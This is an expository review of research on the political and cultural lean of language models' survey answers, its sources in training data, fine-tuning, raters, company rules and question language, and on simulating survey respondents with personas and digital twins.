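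*Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study with newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Across 164 combinations of model, question and method, the median accuracy for individual groups was 0.83 out of 1, but giving every group the same overall average answer did at least as well in 157 of the 164 cases. The researchers also checked whether groups that answer alike in the survey answer alike in the simulation. The median score was 0.06, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. Some models produced differences between groups as large as the real ones, but mostly between the wrong groups.

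This is strong evidence that the models are bad at answering as members of particular demographic groups, but weaker evidence about their default answers, because every prompt in these experiments described a person. Four topics are also too few to show that a bias has no overall direction. Qi and colleagues found a closer match with rich and Western countries across 47 questions, and they present the "machine bias" view as a rival to their own.

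The two findings are compatible because a model's closest match can change from topic to topic, as it did in OpinionQA, and still fall among rich Western populations more often than elsewhere. Atari and colleagues also found that GPT was nearest to Western countries but not especially close to any of them.

### Which claims survive

Röttger and colleagues accept that people's survey answers also change with the wording of a question, but they consider the instability of models much more extreme. Models also err differently from people, who tend to favor options near the top of a list. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models favor the letter A even when it is not at the top. They cite *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which also found that models' response biases are generally not like people's. Wordings that pollsters have found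 safe for people may therefore not be safe for models.

Some of the remedies do carry over. Researchers can shuffle the options, use many wordings and report the range of results. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) adds a baseline by counting how often a model's prediction changes when the prompt stays the same, to show how much of the instability comes from rewording. Its tests included Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it found that models' predictions of survey answers still depended on features of the prompt that should not matter, so the problem has persisted since the models of 2023.

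A better reply is that the skew also appears when models answer without set options. American readers saw a left lean in ordinary replies, and the audit of advice to users in ten countries found an individualist lean on family matters, although its scoring was weak. Neither result can come from A-bias or a missing midpoint. A 2024 study by David Rozado, which *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) relies on, also found that models' political lean kept the same direction across a range of tests. Together, these results are good evidence that, on average and at least in English, models' default answers lean towards the American left and towards the secular, self-expressive values of rich Western countries.

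Claims about a model's exact position are unreliable. On Tao and colleagues' map, GPT-4o was 0.25 units closer to Finland than to the Netherlands. That difference is about a tenth of Mistral-7B's shift with tone, too small to call GPT-4o more Finnish than Dutch. Rankings of models that are close together on such a map are just as doubtful unless the researchers used the same prompts for all of them and showed that the order holds under other wordings. But GPT-4o was more than four units from Jordan, and even the largest shift that Nguyen and Ahmad found would cover less than two-thirds of that distance.

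## Where the skew comes from and what changes it

A model's default answers may lean towards the American left and the values of rich Western countries because of the text it learned from, the people who rated its replies, or the rules its company wrote. The language of the question can also change the answer. Finished chatbots differ in training text, raters and rules all at once, so comparing them reveals little about causes. Experiments that train copies of one model in different ways provide better evidence, but most use models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

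### The text models learn from

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) tested whether partisan text changes a model's politics by giving extra pretraining to two early language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They compiled left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning collections from both news sites and Reddit, making six collections of similar size. After training a model on one of the collections, they gave it the Political Compass test.

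The models generally moved in the direction of the text. RoBERTa moved furthest after training on left-leaning Reddit posts, from 2.97 to −3.03 on a social axis that runs from −10 (libertarian) to 10 (authoritarian). Most shifts were much smaller. Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 on average and news text by 0.64. Neither more partisan text nor more passes through it pushed the model to the extremes. Feng and colleagues suspect that a limited amount of new text cannot undo what a model learned from the far larger amount used in its first training.

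Political Compass scores are unstable, but the partisan text also affected hate speech detection, which doesn't involve agreeing or disagreeing with statements. When Feng and colleagues trained the versions of RoBERTa for this task, those already trained on left-leaning text were better at detecting hate speech against Black and LGBTQ+ people, and those already trained on right-leaning text were better at detecting it against white people. The differences were only one or two points, but they cannot be an artifact of the questionnaire.

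Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *State media control influences large language models*. They first searched CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part, shared long passages with such news, roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword.

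They then further pretrained separate copies of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, on one of three sets of Chinese documents: government-scripted news articles, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or a random sample of other Chinese web text. Each copy then received the same ordinary English-language chatbot training. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's replies to Chinese questions about China's leaders and institutions were more favorable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two sets had weaker effects. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on scripted news replied that China is a democratic country.

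The second set of articles covered the same events as the scripted ones, so the extra effect of the scripted articles probably came from how they described those events. The effect also persisted after the later chatbot training. But Llama 2 had previously been trained on little Chinese text, so a few thousand articles may have changed it more than they would change a commercial model.

### Why Chinese models do not answer like Chinese people

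Chinese models do not have typically Chinese positions on the cultural map, which may seem odd if text has this much influence. Nguyen and Ahmad placed four of them, and all four were in the self-expressive half of the map. Two, Qwen2.5-7B and Yi-6B, scored 3.38 and 3.28 on that axis, close to GPT-4o's 3.66. The one model in the study built for Arabic speakers, AceGPT, refused too many questions to be placed, so it is not evidence either way. But a 2024 study by Naous and colleagues, which Nguyen and Ahmad cite, found that even models trained only on Arabic tend to default to a Western setting when prompted in Arabic.

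*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* reports an experiment in which three models rated how important God is in their lives, from 1 to 10, while answering as people of various ages, sexes and education levels from China, Slovakia and the United States. In China, 52% of people answer 1. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B mostly answered 7 or 8, even when answering as Chinese people, and the gap between its answers and the Chinese public's was the largest for any pairing of model and country. The paper suggests that raters had rewarded moderately positive answers about God as safer, but it did not test this. Qwen3-4B is also a small model, and small models often give the same answer for nearly everyone they answer as. Google's Gemma 3, for example, chose 7 for almost every person.

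These results count against the idea that a model inherits the culture of its developer's country. They are weaker evidence against the idea that training text influences the model's culture, because a Chinese company can train on a great deal of English.

Models also learn from other models' replies. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*) gave versions of Llama different opinions, then used those versions to train smaller models, some from other developers. The opinions carried over even when the training material contained no explicit opinion questions. A developer in Beijing who trained a model on an American model's replies could therefore give it the American model's opinions without noticing.

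### Example replies

Most developers add a stage between pretraining and feedback training called supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies. Comparing a pretrained model with a finished chatbot measures the combined effect of both later stages, so a change that seems to come from the raters may come from the example replies.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested models repeatedly during training to separate the effects of its stages. They asked four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" GPT-4o classified the stance of each free-form reply as support, opposition or neutral. Two of the researchers checked a sample of these classifications and agreed with 92% of them.

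The example replies had a large and early effect. The researchers trained some models on WildChat, a set of real conversations with GPT-3.5, and others on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks and replies. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the neutrality of the smaller Llama model's replies by 38 percentage points, and nearly all of the change came in the first tenth of the training. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this effect to GPT-3.5, which often gave neutral replies. Training on Alpaca raised neutrality by only 1 point but support for immigration by 15. Alpaca is meant to teach models to follow instructions, so a developer could easily choose it without thinking about immigration.

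Feedback training on a standard dataset changed these opinions less. One of the three methods Bhatia and colleagues tried raised support on climate change by 27 points, although none changed opinions on abortion by more than 13 points. Their conclusion that feedback training rarely shifts a model's values is therefore a little too strong. They found that the effect is generally weak because the preferred and rejected replies in standard datasets usually take much the same position, so the ratings contain little information about values. When they built a dataset in which the two replies clearly disagreed, feedback training changed the models' positions.

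### Who gives the feedback

The raters' backgrounds are the most popular explanation for the skew, but they don't seem to fully explain it. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, note that Ouyang and colleagues, who trained OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022, relied mostly on English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia. If models simply absorbed their raters' opinions, OpenAI's early models should have resembled Southeast Asians as well as Americans. But Atari and colleagues found that GPT's closest matches were the United States, Uruguay and a group of mostly Western countries. Raters normally follow a company's instructions, so their ratings may reflect what they think the company wants more than what they believe.

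Ryan and colleagues compared pretrained models with the chatbots that developers had built from them. They used 245 questions that people in each of seven countries had answered, and measured how much closer each model's answers were to Americans' answers than to those of people in other countries. The table gives the results for Llama 2 in percentage points. A negative figure means that the model's answers were closer to the other country's.

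| Country compared with the United States | Llama 2 after pretraining | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The other chatbots showed similar trends, and similarity to Germany or Australia did not change significantly. Every model was closer to Nigerians than to Americans after pretraining, but this reversed once it became a chatbot. Part of the reversal could be an artifact, because the pretrained models split their answers almost evenly among the options, which tends to make them look closer to whichever public is most divided.

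This comparison also cannot show whether the raters were responsible, because Meta never released the version of Llama 2 that had been trained on example replies but not yet on ratings. Ryan and colleagues could separate the two stages for other models, using a game in which the model guessed a secret word from a conversation. Training on example replies raised one model's accuracy by 29 points with American speakers, 20 with Nigerian speakers and 15 with Indian speakers. Training on ratings afterwards made much less difference. The game tests comprehension rather than opinion, but the result fits Bhatia and colleagues' finding that the example replies matter most.

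A reward model, which scores a chatbot's replies during training, can also have a strong bias that training does not pass on to the chatbot. The chatbot Starling learned from a reward model trained on ratings from GPT-4 rather than people. Ryan and colleagues had this reward model score replies naming different countries in answer to 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag. Its ranking of countries correlated at 0.93 with Americans' ranking in a 2017 Gallup poll. But Starling did not adopt this ranking, and its preferences stayed close to those of the pretrained model it came from. Ryan and colleagues think this is because such questions rarely came up in Starling's training.

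Both findings complicate the obvious remedy of recruiting raters from more countries. PRISM, a dataset that Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, is a leading example of this approach. It includes 8,100 prompts about values from people in 75 countries, and Bhatia and colleagues took their test questions from it. More varied raters can change a model's values only if the prompts raise questions on which people disagree and the replies they choose between take different sides. For example, a rater in Amman cannot teach the model a Jordanian answer if both replies are versions of the same liberal one.

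### How training amplifies an imbalance

Liu and colleagues tested whether training examples with a slight lean produce a model with a slight lean. From Santurkar and colleagues' survey questions, they selected 200 on which most Democrats and most Republicans give different answers, and wrote 25 rewordings of each question they used for training. They made 11 training sets, in which the Democratic answer appeared in 0%, 10% and so on up to 100% of the examples. They did the same for pairs of groups that differ in education and in religion. They used each set to train three pretrained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

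They measured the result with an agreement score:

agreement with Democrats = D / (D + R)

Here D is the number of questions on which the model gives the Democrats' most common answer, and R is the number on which it gives the Republicans'. If 60% of the training examples were Democratic and the trained model scored 0.75, training would have amplified the imbalance by 0.15.

All the models amplified the imbalance on questions that the training had covered. The pattern remained when Liu and colleagues used the probabilities of all of a model's possible answers instead of counting only the most likely one. The models also moved towards the more common side on questions that the training had not covered, but less. Letting a model reason before it answered brought its score close to the actual mix. The shift on questions outside the training shows that uneven examples on some subjects can affect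 a model's answers on others, which may help explain how companies end up with models that lean in ways they did not intend.

Whether balanced examples can remove an existing lean depends on the type of training. Another round of supervised fine-tuning brought even extreme versions of Llama back to an equal score when the new examples were close to evenly split. Direct preference optimization, a common form of feedback training that makes a preferred reply more likely than a rejected one, left the lean largely in place, and removing a strong lean took a clear majority of examples from the opposing party. Some combinations of methods failed with every mix of examples. Liu and colleagues tested only questions that the training had covered, so their results do not show whether the correction would carry over to new ones.

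A model can also get an equal score without being neutral. One that gives the Democratic answer on guns and abortion and the Republican answer on taxes and immigration scores 0.5, even though all four answers are partisan.

### Company guidelines

Guidelines are the hardest cause to isolate, because outsiders cannot train the same commercial model with and without them. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* compares how finished models assess political figures. This can show that companies' models differ, but not whether guidelines, training text or raters cause the difference.

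American companies' guidelines mainly cover whether a model should take a side. Rules such as Claude's default of giving balanced perspectives can explain why a chatbot declines to give an opinion, but not why its answers lean left when a survey doesn't let it decline.

China is a clearer case because companies there have to follow government rules on content, including political content. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of sensitive questions about China. The Chinese models varied more than the rules might suggest. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and listed the main areas. DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions, while other recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed the government's position.

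Some developers have retrained Alibaba's Qwen models to be less favorable to the Chinese government. Ozerov found that this worked for some of the models, although the original lean could still appear. Chinese models also tended to give less favorable answers when run inside software for coding agents, with no change in their training. A model trained under one set of rules can therefore express different opinions in different settings.

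### The language of the question

Waight and colleagues asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Research assistants then compared pairs of GPT-3.5's replies, all translated into one language, without knowing which was which. They judged the reply to the Chinese question more favorable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions not about China, the figure was about 50%, as expected by chance. When an AI model did the judging, the same pattern appeared in other models and was stronger in larger ones (84.0% for GPT-4o, compared with 72.6% for GPT-3.5). The pattern also appeared with real users' questions.

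The researchers extended the test to 37 countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. The less free a country's media, the more the models' replies in that language tended to favor its government compared with their replies in English. This is only a correlation, but it is what one would expect if state-controlled news in the training text affects models.

Ozerov found the same effect of the Chinese language in most of the current American and Chinese models he tested, but it was much larger in the Chinese ones. American companies do not have to please the Chinese government, so the effect in their models probably comes from the training text. The larger effect in Chinese models could be due to the rules their makers follow, or to a larger share of Chinese text in their training data.

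Language may also be a clue about the audience. When Ozerov told models that they were running at a company in mainland China, some gave more favorable answers than when the company was in the United States. A question in Chinese could lead a model to assume it is running in mainland China without being told.

Praise for a government differs from people's views on divorce or religion, so a model asked in Chinese doesn't necessarily answer like the Chinese public. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked four large models 101 World Values Survey questions in seven languages. Using people's own language changed the models' answers, but it improved the match with those people only for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and only slightly. The match got slightly worse for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and clearly worse for the Chinese model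 Qwen3-235B.

### Telling current models which country to answer for

Wedgwood and colleagues also tried three ways of mentioning a country: the user said where they were from, the model had to answer as if it came from the country, or the model had to predict how someone from there would answer. The table shows the average distance from the real answers in 13 countries (lower is better), with Canada represented only by French speakers. For questions with ordered options, this distance is 1 minus the match score.

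| Model | No country, in English | User is from the country | Answer as if from the country | Predict someone's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.343 | 0.336 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.312 | 0.292 | 0.291 | 0.293 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.366 | 0.324 | 0.309 | 0.291 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.317 | 0.324 | 0.297 | 0.283 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, for which all three prompts helped about equally. The prompts moved the average, but most of the gap remained. Gemini's figures are less complete than the others' because it gave usable answers to only 79% of the prediction prompts.

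The gains were largest for Jordan and other places where people's values differ most visibly from the models' defaults, and on subjects such as religion. GPT-5.4 improved by only 0.010 for Great Britain and 0.025 for the United States. The models seem to reproduce the broad outlines of a culture better than its details. On trust in institutions, for example, GPT-5.4 overestimated Indians' trust and missed the unusually high trust that Chinese people report.

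This experiment could not show whether the spread of answers recovered, because each model answered each question only once per prompt and country. A single answer cannot match a divided public. If people answer a four-option question 40/30/20/10, the closest single answer is the second option, which is still 0.27 away from the public's distribution of answers. Some of the remaining gap in the table is therefore unavoidable with this method.

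Wedgwood and colleagues also tested smaller models built for particular languages. When the Arabic model Jais had to predict Arab respondents' answers, it did slightly worse than its own default answers, while GPT-5.4 improved on its defaults by 0.114. A model whose defaults were already closer to Arab opinion would have less room to improve, so these figures do not show that Jais matches Arab respondents worse than GPT-5.4 does.

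### Personas built from survey answers

When a prompt gives only a country's name, the model has to infer what people there believe. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, instead used real respondents' answers to the questions behind the cultural map to create short descriptions of a person's values. A model then answered other survey questions once for each description, and the researchers averaged the results for the country.

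They tested 12 models on ten countries, nine of them at the outer edges of the cultural map. For most combinations of model and country, the predicted averages were closer to the real ones when the prompt included these descriptions than when it gave only a country or a person's demographic details. Predictions improved most for Ghana and other countries that models usually match badly. They also improved on questions that the descriptions did not use, although some of these were closely related to questions that the descriptions did use. For example, someone's view of God's importance is a good predictor of their other religious answers.

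The spread of answers remained much too narrow, so the researchers added a separate correction. If a model gives option k a probability of p, and r is the option's number on the scale, the corrected probability is proportional to:

p^(1/T) × e^(βr)

A value of T above 1 flattens the distribution, which also pulls the average towards the middle of the scale, so β shifts the average back. Suppose 1%, 4%, 15%, 70% and 10% of a model's answers fall on points 1 to 5 of a scale, giving an average of 3.84. Setting T to 2 alone lowers the average to 3.58. Choosing β to restore the average changes the percentages to roughly 3%, 7%, 17%, 49% and 24%, with nearly twice the original variance.

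After this correction, the spread was much closer to that of real answers. The researchers chose T for each question using only the other questions, so the result also held on questions not used to choose it. But the correction only stretches the model's distribution and adds no information about who disagrees or why. The method also requires a good existing survey of the country.

### Training on survey answers

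Developers can also train a model directly on people's survey answers. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* reports an attempt with two of its three models, the Polish Bielik-11B and the Chinese Qwen3-4B. For each, the researchers picked the five demographic groups it matched worst, which were all American for Bielik and all Chinese for Qwen. They trained the model on these groups' answers to about 200 questions unrelated to religion, then tested it again on the importance of God.

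Bielik's distance from its five target groups fell by 16.8% on average, so its training carried over to a new subject. Qwen's distance rose by 13.9%. Qwen is smaller and started further from its targets, but two models are too few to establish why the results differed. The training examples gave only each group's most common answer, so they left out disagreement within a group.

The training also changed Bielik's answers for groups it was not meant to affect. Bielik learned to rate God as more important for almost everyone. This improved its match with Slovaks, whose average answer is close to Americans', by 10.4%, but its distance from Chinese groups, who are much less religious, grew by 50.2%. The average change across all 58 groups outside the training was not statistically significant, because the gains and losses partly cancelled out. The five groups that Bielik matched worst were all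 American before the training and all Chinese people aged 50 or over afterwards.

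## How simulated survey respondents work

Silicon sampling also relies on telling a model which country or person to answer for. A researcher describes many people to a language model, has it answer a survey as each of them, and treats the answers as a sample of the public. The main attractions are speed and low cost. Pew gets answers from only about 3% of the people it approaches, while a model can fill in thousands of questionnaires in a few hours.

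### Personas, twins and predicted shares

Most simulated respondents are demographic personas. A researcher gives the model a short description of a person, such as their age, sex, education, religion and party, and the model answers as someone who fits it. For a digital twin, the researcher gives the model detailed data about one real person, such as an interview transcript or dozens of earlier survey answers. The twin is meant to answer new questions as that person would.

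A researcher can also have a model predict what share of a group would choose each answer, instead of simulating individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) scores a system on such predictions. On new questions from the kinds of survey in its training data, the system's total variation distance from the real shares was 0.045, meaning about 4.5% of a group's predicted answers would have to change to match the real ones. Using the national shares for every group would also have scored well, with a distance of 0.056, because groups within a country often answer similarly.

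A company choosing between two slogans may need only the predicted share of people who prefer each one, but studying which opinions go together requires simulated individuals who each answer many questions.

### From a profile to a result

*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026), for example, used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to simulate the 2,012 people in Singapore who had answered the World Values Survey.

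The researcher first needs a set of profiles that resembles the population. These can come from a census or a survey. If they come from a survey, each simulated person has a real counterpart. Lam and colleagues used 14 characteristics of each respondent, including age, religion, ethnicity, job and the language spoken at home.

The next step is to write each profile as a prompt and add the question. An invented American example might read:

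> It is 2026, and a researcher is visiting people for a national survey. You are a 58-year-old woman in a small town in Ohio. You finished high school, work part-time in a pharmacy and have two grown children. You are a Methodist and go to church most weeks. You call yourself a political moderate. Answer as this person would, with only a number. Should your state spend more on buses and trains, even if taxes go up? 1 = definitely, 2 = probably, 3 = probably not, 4 = definitely not.

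Because a model's replies vary from run to run, Lam and colleagues ran every profile 30 times. If the woman from Ohio answered "probably not" in 18 runs and "probably" in the other 12, she would count as 0.6 of a respondent for "probably not" and 0.4 for "probably".

The researcher adds up the answers across all the profiles to get the simulated public's opinion distribution. Survey weights work as they do for real respondents. The researcher then compares the result with real people's answers to the same question, if available.

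In Singapore, the simulated averages on 27 questions about immigration and ethics were typically about 0.4 standard deviations from the real ones. Lam and colleagues call this moderately faithful. When asked how justifiable divorce is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always), real Singaporeans averaged 4.1 and the simulated ones averaged at least 6.0. Simulated people gave the same answer as their real counterparts only about 40% of the time.

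Researchers must also decide how many questions to ask at once. Lam and colleagues reviewed 75 silicon sampling preprints. In 66 of them, researchers asked one question or a small group of questions at a time and started a fresh session for each, which prevents earlier answers from influencing later ones. Giving GPT-5.4 the whole questionnaire in one prompt cut the running time from 335 hours to 50 and the cost from $604 to $302, and brought the results slightly closer to the real survey's. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models to simulate human data* (2025) examines four more choices: the model, how much randomness or reasoning to allow, how much demographic detail to include, and how to obtain answers on a scale. A researcher who tries many combinations and reports only the best one will make the method look more accurate than it is.

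### Why a skewed model might still imitate other people

Silicon sampling could work even if models' default answers lean towards liberal Americans and rich Western countries, because a model may be able to predict a group's answers without giving them by default. Similarly, an experienced Democratic canvasser may be able to predict what a conservative churchgoer will say about abortion without agreeing with any of it.

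Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, introduced silicon sampling and gave this argument a mathematical form. The share of a population that supports something depends on how each group answers and how large each group is:

overall support = sum over groups of (support within the group × the group's share of the population)

Suppose 70% of city dwellers and 30% of rural people support a new railway, and city dwellers wrote three-quarters of the text that a model learned from. A model that reproduced the opinions in this text would show 60% support. If the country is half urban and half rural, the true figure is 50%. The model reproduces each group's opinions correctly but in the wrong proportions, so a researcher can correct the result by asking the model to answer as equal numbers of city dwellers and rural people. Pollsters use weights to make the same kind of correction.

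This works only if the model has also learned each group's opinions correctly. Prompts seem to bring out some of that knowledge. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a simulation of the European Social Survey in which the simulated national averages were almost unrelated to the real ones (median correlation −0.03). Adding each respondent's country to the prompt raised the correlation to 0.52. In Santurkar and colleagues' tests, however, naming a group helped only modestly.

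A model's default political lean can also carry over into the answers it gives when imitating a respondent. Argyle and colleagues used davinci, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3. It had only been pretrained and showed little political lean in OpinionQA, so their results may not hold for models with feedback training.

### GPT-3 as a sample of American voters

Argyle and colleagues use the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how accurately a model reproduces the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social backgrounds found in human groups. They propose four criteria. People should be unable to tell the model's answers from human ones. Readers should be able to work out key facts about the person described in the prompt from the answers. The answers should follow naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content. They should also show the same relationships between ideas, demographics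 and behavior as human data do. Argyle and colleagues set no threshold for any of these criteria, but ask for repeated evidence from different data sources and groups.

In one test, GPT-3 took the role of people from an earlier survey and listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans. Human judges thought 61.7% of the real people's lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's were written by people, so they could not tell the two kinds of list apart. They correctly guessed the writer's party for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's, compared with 33% by chance. The result is encouraging, but a list of only four words gives GPT-3 few chances to make a mistake.

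In the best-known test, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 profiles of people from the American National Election Studies, including their race, age, church attendance, ideology and party. They checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to a Republican or a Democratic vote. The table shows how often this prediction matched the person's reported vote.

| Voters | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
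| Everyone | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| Strong partisans | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Weak partisans | 74% | 74% | 82% |
| Independents who lean to neither party | 59% | 62% | 53% |

GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it could not have included the 2020 results. But most of its success at predicting votes could be achieved without a sophisticated model of society. The prompts included each person's party, and a simple rule that everyone votes for their own party would also do very well with strong partisans. Independents are harder to predict, and GPT-3 did little better than a coin flip on them in 2020. Argyle and colleagues reply that political scientists also find this group especially hard to predict.

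The totals were close in 2012, when GPT-3 predicted a Republican share of 39.1% and the share among real respondents was 40.4%. In 2020, GPT-3 predicted 47.2% and the respondents' share was 41.2%. The total was therefore less accurate in the year with the best individual predictions. This can happen because individual mistakes cancel out in a total only when they go in opposite directions.

Argyle and colleagues also gave GPT-3 each person's answers to 11 questions from the 2016 survey and had it predict the twelfth. On a scale from 0 to 1, the relationships between pairs of answers were on average 0.026 weaker in GPT-3's data than in the real data. This is better evidence than the vote totals, because it shows that GPT-3 had learned which answers go together. However, Argyle and colleagues were testing the pattern across the whole sample, and did not expect GPT-3 to reproduce any particular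 person's answers.

### Twins of a thousand Americans

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to predict how particular people would answer. They recruited 1,052 Americans for two-hour spoken interviews with an AI about their life stories and views on society. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. To simulate a person, the researchers put that person's whole transcript into a model's prompt and told the model to imitate the interviewee.

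The participants also answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, and answered them again two weeks later. The simulations matched people's first answers on 68.85% of questions, while people matched their own first answers on 81.25%. The simulations became known as "85% accurate" because the first number divided by the second is 0.85, not because they gave the right answer 85% of the time. The adjustment is fair, since nobody can expect a simulation to predict a person's answers better than that person does. But it makes the result sound more impressive than it is unless readers also know how well a simple guess would do.

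Park and colleagues' 2026 revision, which uses the newer model Claude Opus 5.5, includes that comparison.

| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic description | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

When accuracy is divided by 79.5%, people's consistency with their own answers, the best simulation scores 0.92, but giving everyone the most common answer scores 0.75. It is more informative to measure how much of the gap between this baseline and people's own consistency each simulation closes. Simulations based on both the interview and the survey close about two-thirds of the gap, those based on the interview alone close half, and those based on a demographic description close about a twentieth.

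Demographic personas therefore carry very little information about individuals, even with a very capable model. Park and colleagues found that these personas agreed with the real person only 61% of the time, but with a simulation given no information about that person 75% of the time. The simulations based on interviews and surveys agreed more often with the real person (73%) than with the no-information simulation (64%).

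Part of the improvement comes from the model finding answers in the interviews, which directly state the answer to about one survey question in ten and give some basis for inferring another four in ten. If someone mentions being a full-time student, for example, the model can infer that he probably has no supervisor at work. Long interviews may not be necessary, since accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript.

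The twins were much less successful at predicting behavior. Participants played five economic games, in which they could keep money or share it with others. None of the prompted simulations predicted their choices better than guessing the average choice for everyone. People's descriptions of themselves in an interview may not reveal how they act when money is at stake.

### Unseen questions in Taiwan

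Few researchers can interview a thousand people for two hours each. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a cheaper twin, built from survey answers, on 1,206 people in Taiwan who were surveyed after the 2024 elections. The researchers gave three open-weight models each person's demographic details and answers to 28 questions, and had them predict the person's answers to 14 others. For comparison, they trained a random forest, a standard statistical method that combines the predictions of many decision trees. The forest learned from the complete answers of about 960 other respondents.

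| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 46.6% |
| Statistical model with demographics only | 47.0% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 47.6% |
| gpt-oss (120B) | 51.3% |
| Qwen3.5 (27B) | 52.1% |
| Random forest | 58.3% |

Ku and colleagues emphasize that Qwen3.5 came within about 6 percentage points of the random forest without training on any Taiwanese respondents' answers. This matters in places where nobody has a large survey to train on. But the prompts also included the share of the population that had chosen each answer, so the models could have scored 46.6% without using any information about the individual. Qwen3.5 scored 5.5 points above that baseline, and the random forest scored 11.7 points above it.

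Demographic details alone were almost useless here too, even for a statistical model trained on Taiwanese data. Demographic personas therefore work poorly partly because people of the same age, sex and education disagree about politics.

Accuracy also depended heavily on the subject. The language models averaged 67% on which party would best improve welfare, slightly above the random forest. They averaged only 23%, compared with the random forest's 56%, on the central dispute in Taiwanese politics, which is whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification with China. Ku and colleagues suspect that this question's 11-point scale made it difficult, and that the models' caution about a sensitive subject may have contributed.

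### Predicting the results of experiments

Simulated respondents look considerably better when used to predict how a group will react to something. Steve Bickley, of Queensland University of Technology, discusses a study in *Nature* (2026) led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar. Her team collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants in total. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to see different versions of a message, then compare the groups' answers. The team had GPT-4 answer as a range of Americans who had seen each version, then predicted the message's effect by subtracting the average simulated answer for one version from the average for the other.

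GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the 469 real effects. Ku and colleagues cite an adjusted correlation of 0.91 from an earlier version of the study. GPT-4 did about as well as the combined forecasts of many people. The correlation remained high for experiments that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model cannot simply have remembered the results. In 15 other very large studies, the correlation was lower, but similar to that of experts' combined forecasts.

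However, the predicted effects were too large, which can happen even when predictions correlate strongly with the real effects. If three messages change opinion by 1, 2 and 4 points and a model predicts 3, 6 and 12, the correlation is perfect but every prediction is three times too high. In the revised version of Park and colleagues' study, even the best simulations overestimated the effects in five experiments by a median factor of 4.9. A researcher could use such predictions to choose the most promising of ten messages, but would recruit far too few people if they used them to set the sample size.

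Training models on experimental data may improve their predictions. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. On studies left out of training, their best model's predictions were 36% closer to the real distributions of answers than those of the model they started with.

### What a good result would establish

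When a simulation matches a survey, the model has evidently learned something about how people's answers vary with their background, at least for that subject and country. Argyle and colleagues suggest using simulated respondents to try out questions and choose hypotheses before paying for a human survey. Their experiment with the four-word lists cost $29.

A simulation's success on one subject is weak evidence that it will succeed on another, as the results from Taiwan show. In *Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), Anthis and colleagues argue for simulation but also set out five challenges. According to Ku and colleagues, Anthis's group considers the most fundamental challenge to be simulating people in settings that a model's training data cover poorly. Simulations would be most valuable in those settings, but researchers also have the least human data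 there to check them against.

A simulation that matches a whole population can still get individuals wrong, and the reverse is also possible. A good match would not make the model's default answers more representative. Accurate predictions would not show that the model understands why people hold their views, a distinction Bickley stresses.

### A measurement or a forecast

In *Frontiers in Making up People* (2026), the computer scientist Ben Recht questions what a simulated poll is by asking whether ordinary polls are measurements or forecasts. A measurement describes something that exists now, such as the share of likely voters who favor a candidate today, while a forecast predicts something that hasn't happened yet, such as the number of ballots the candidate will receive.

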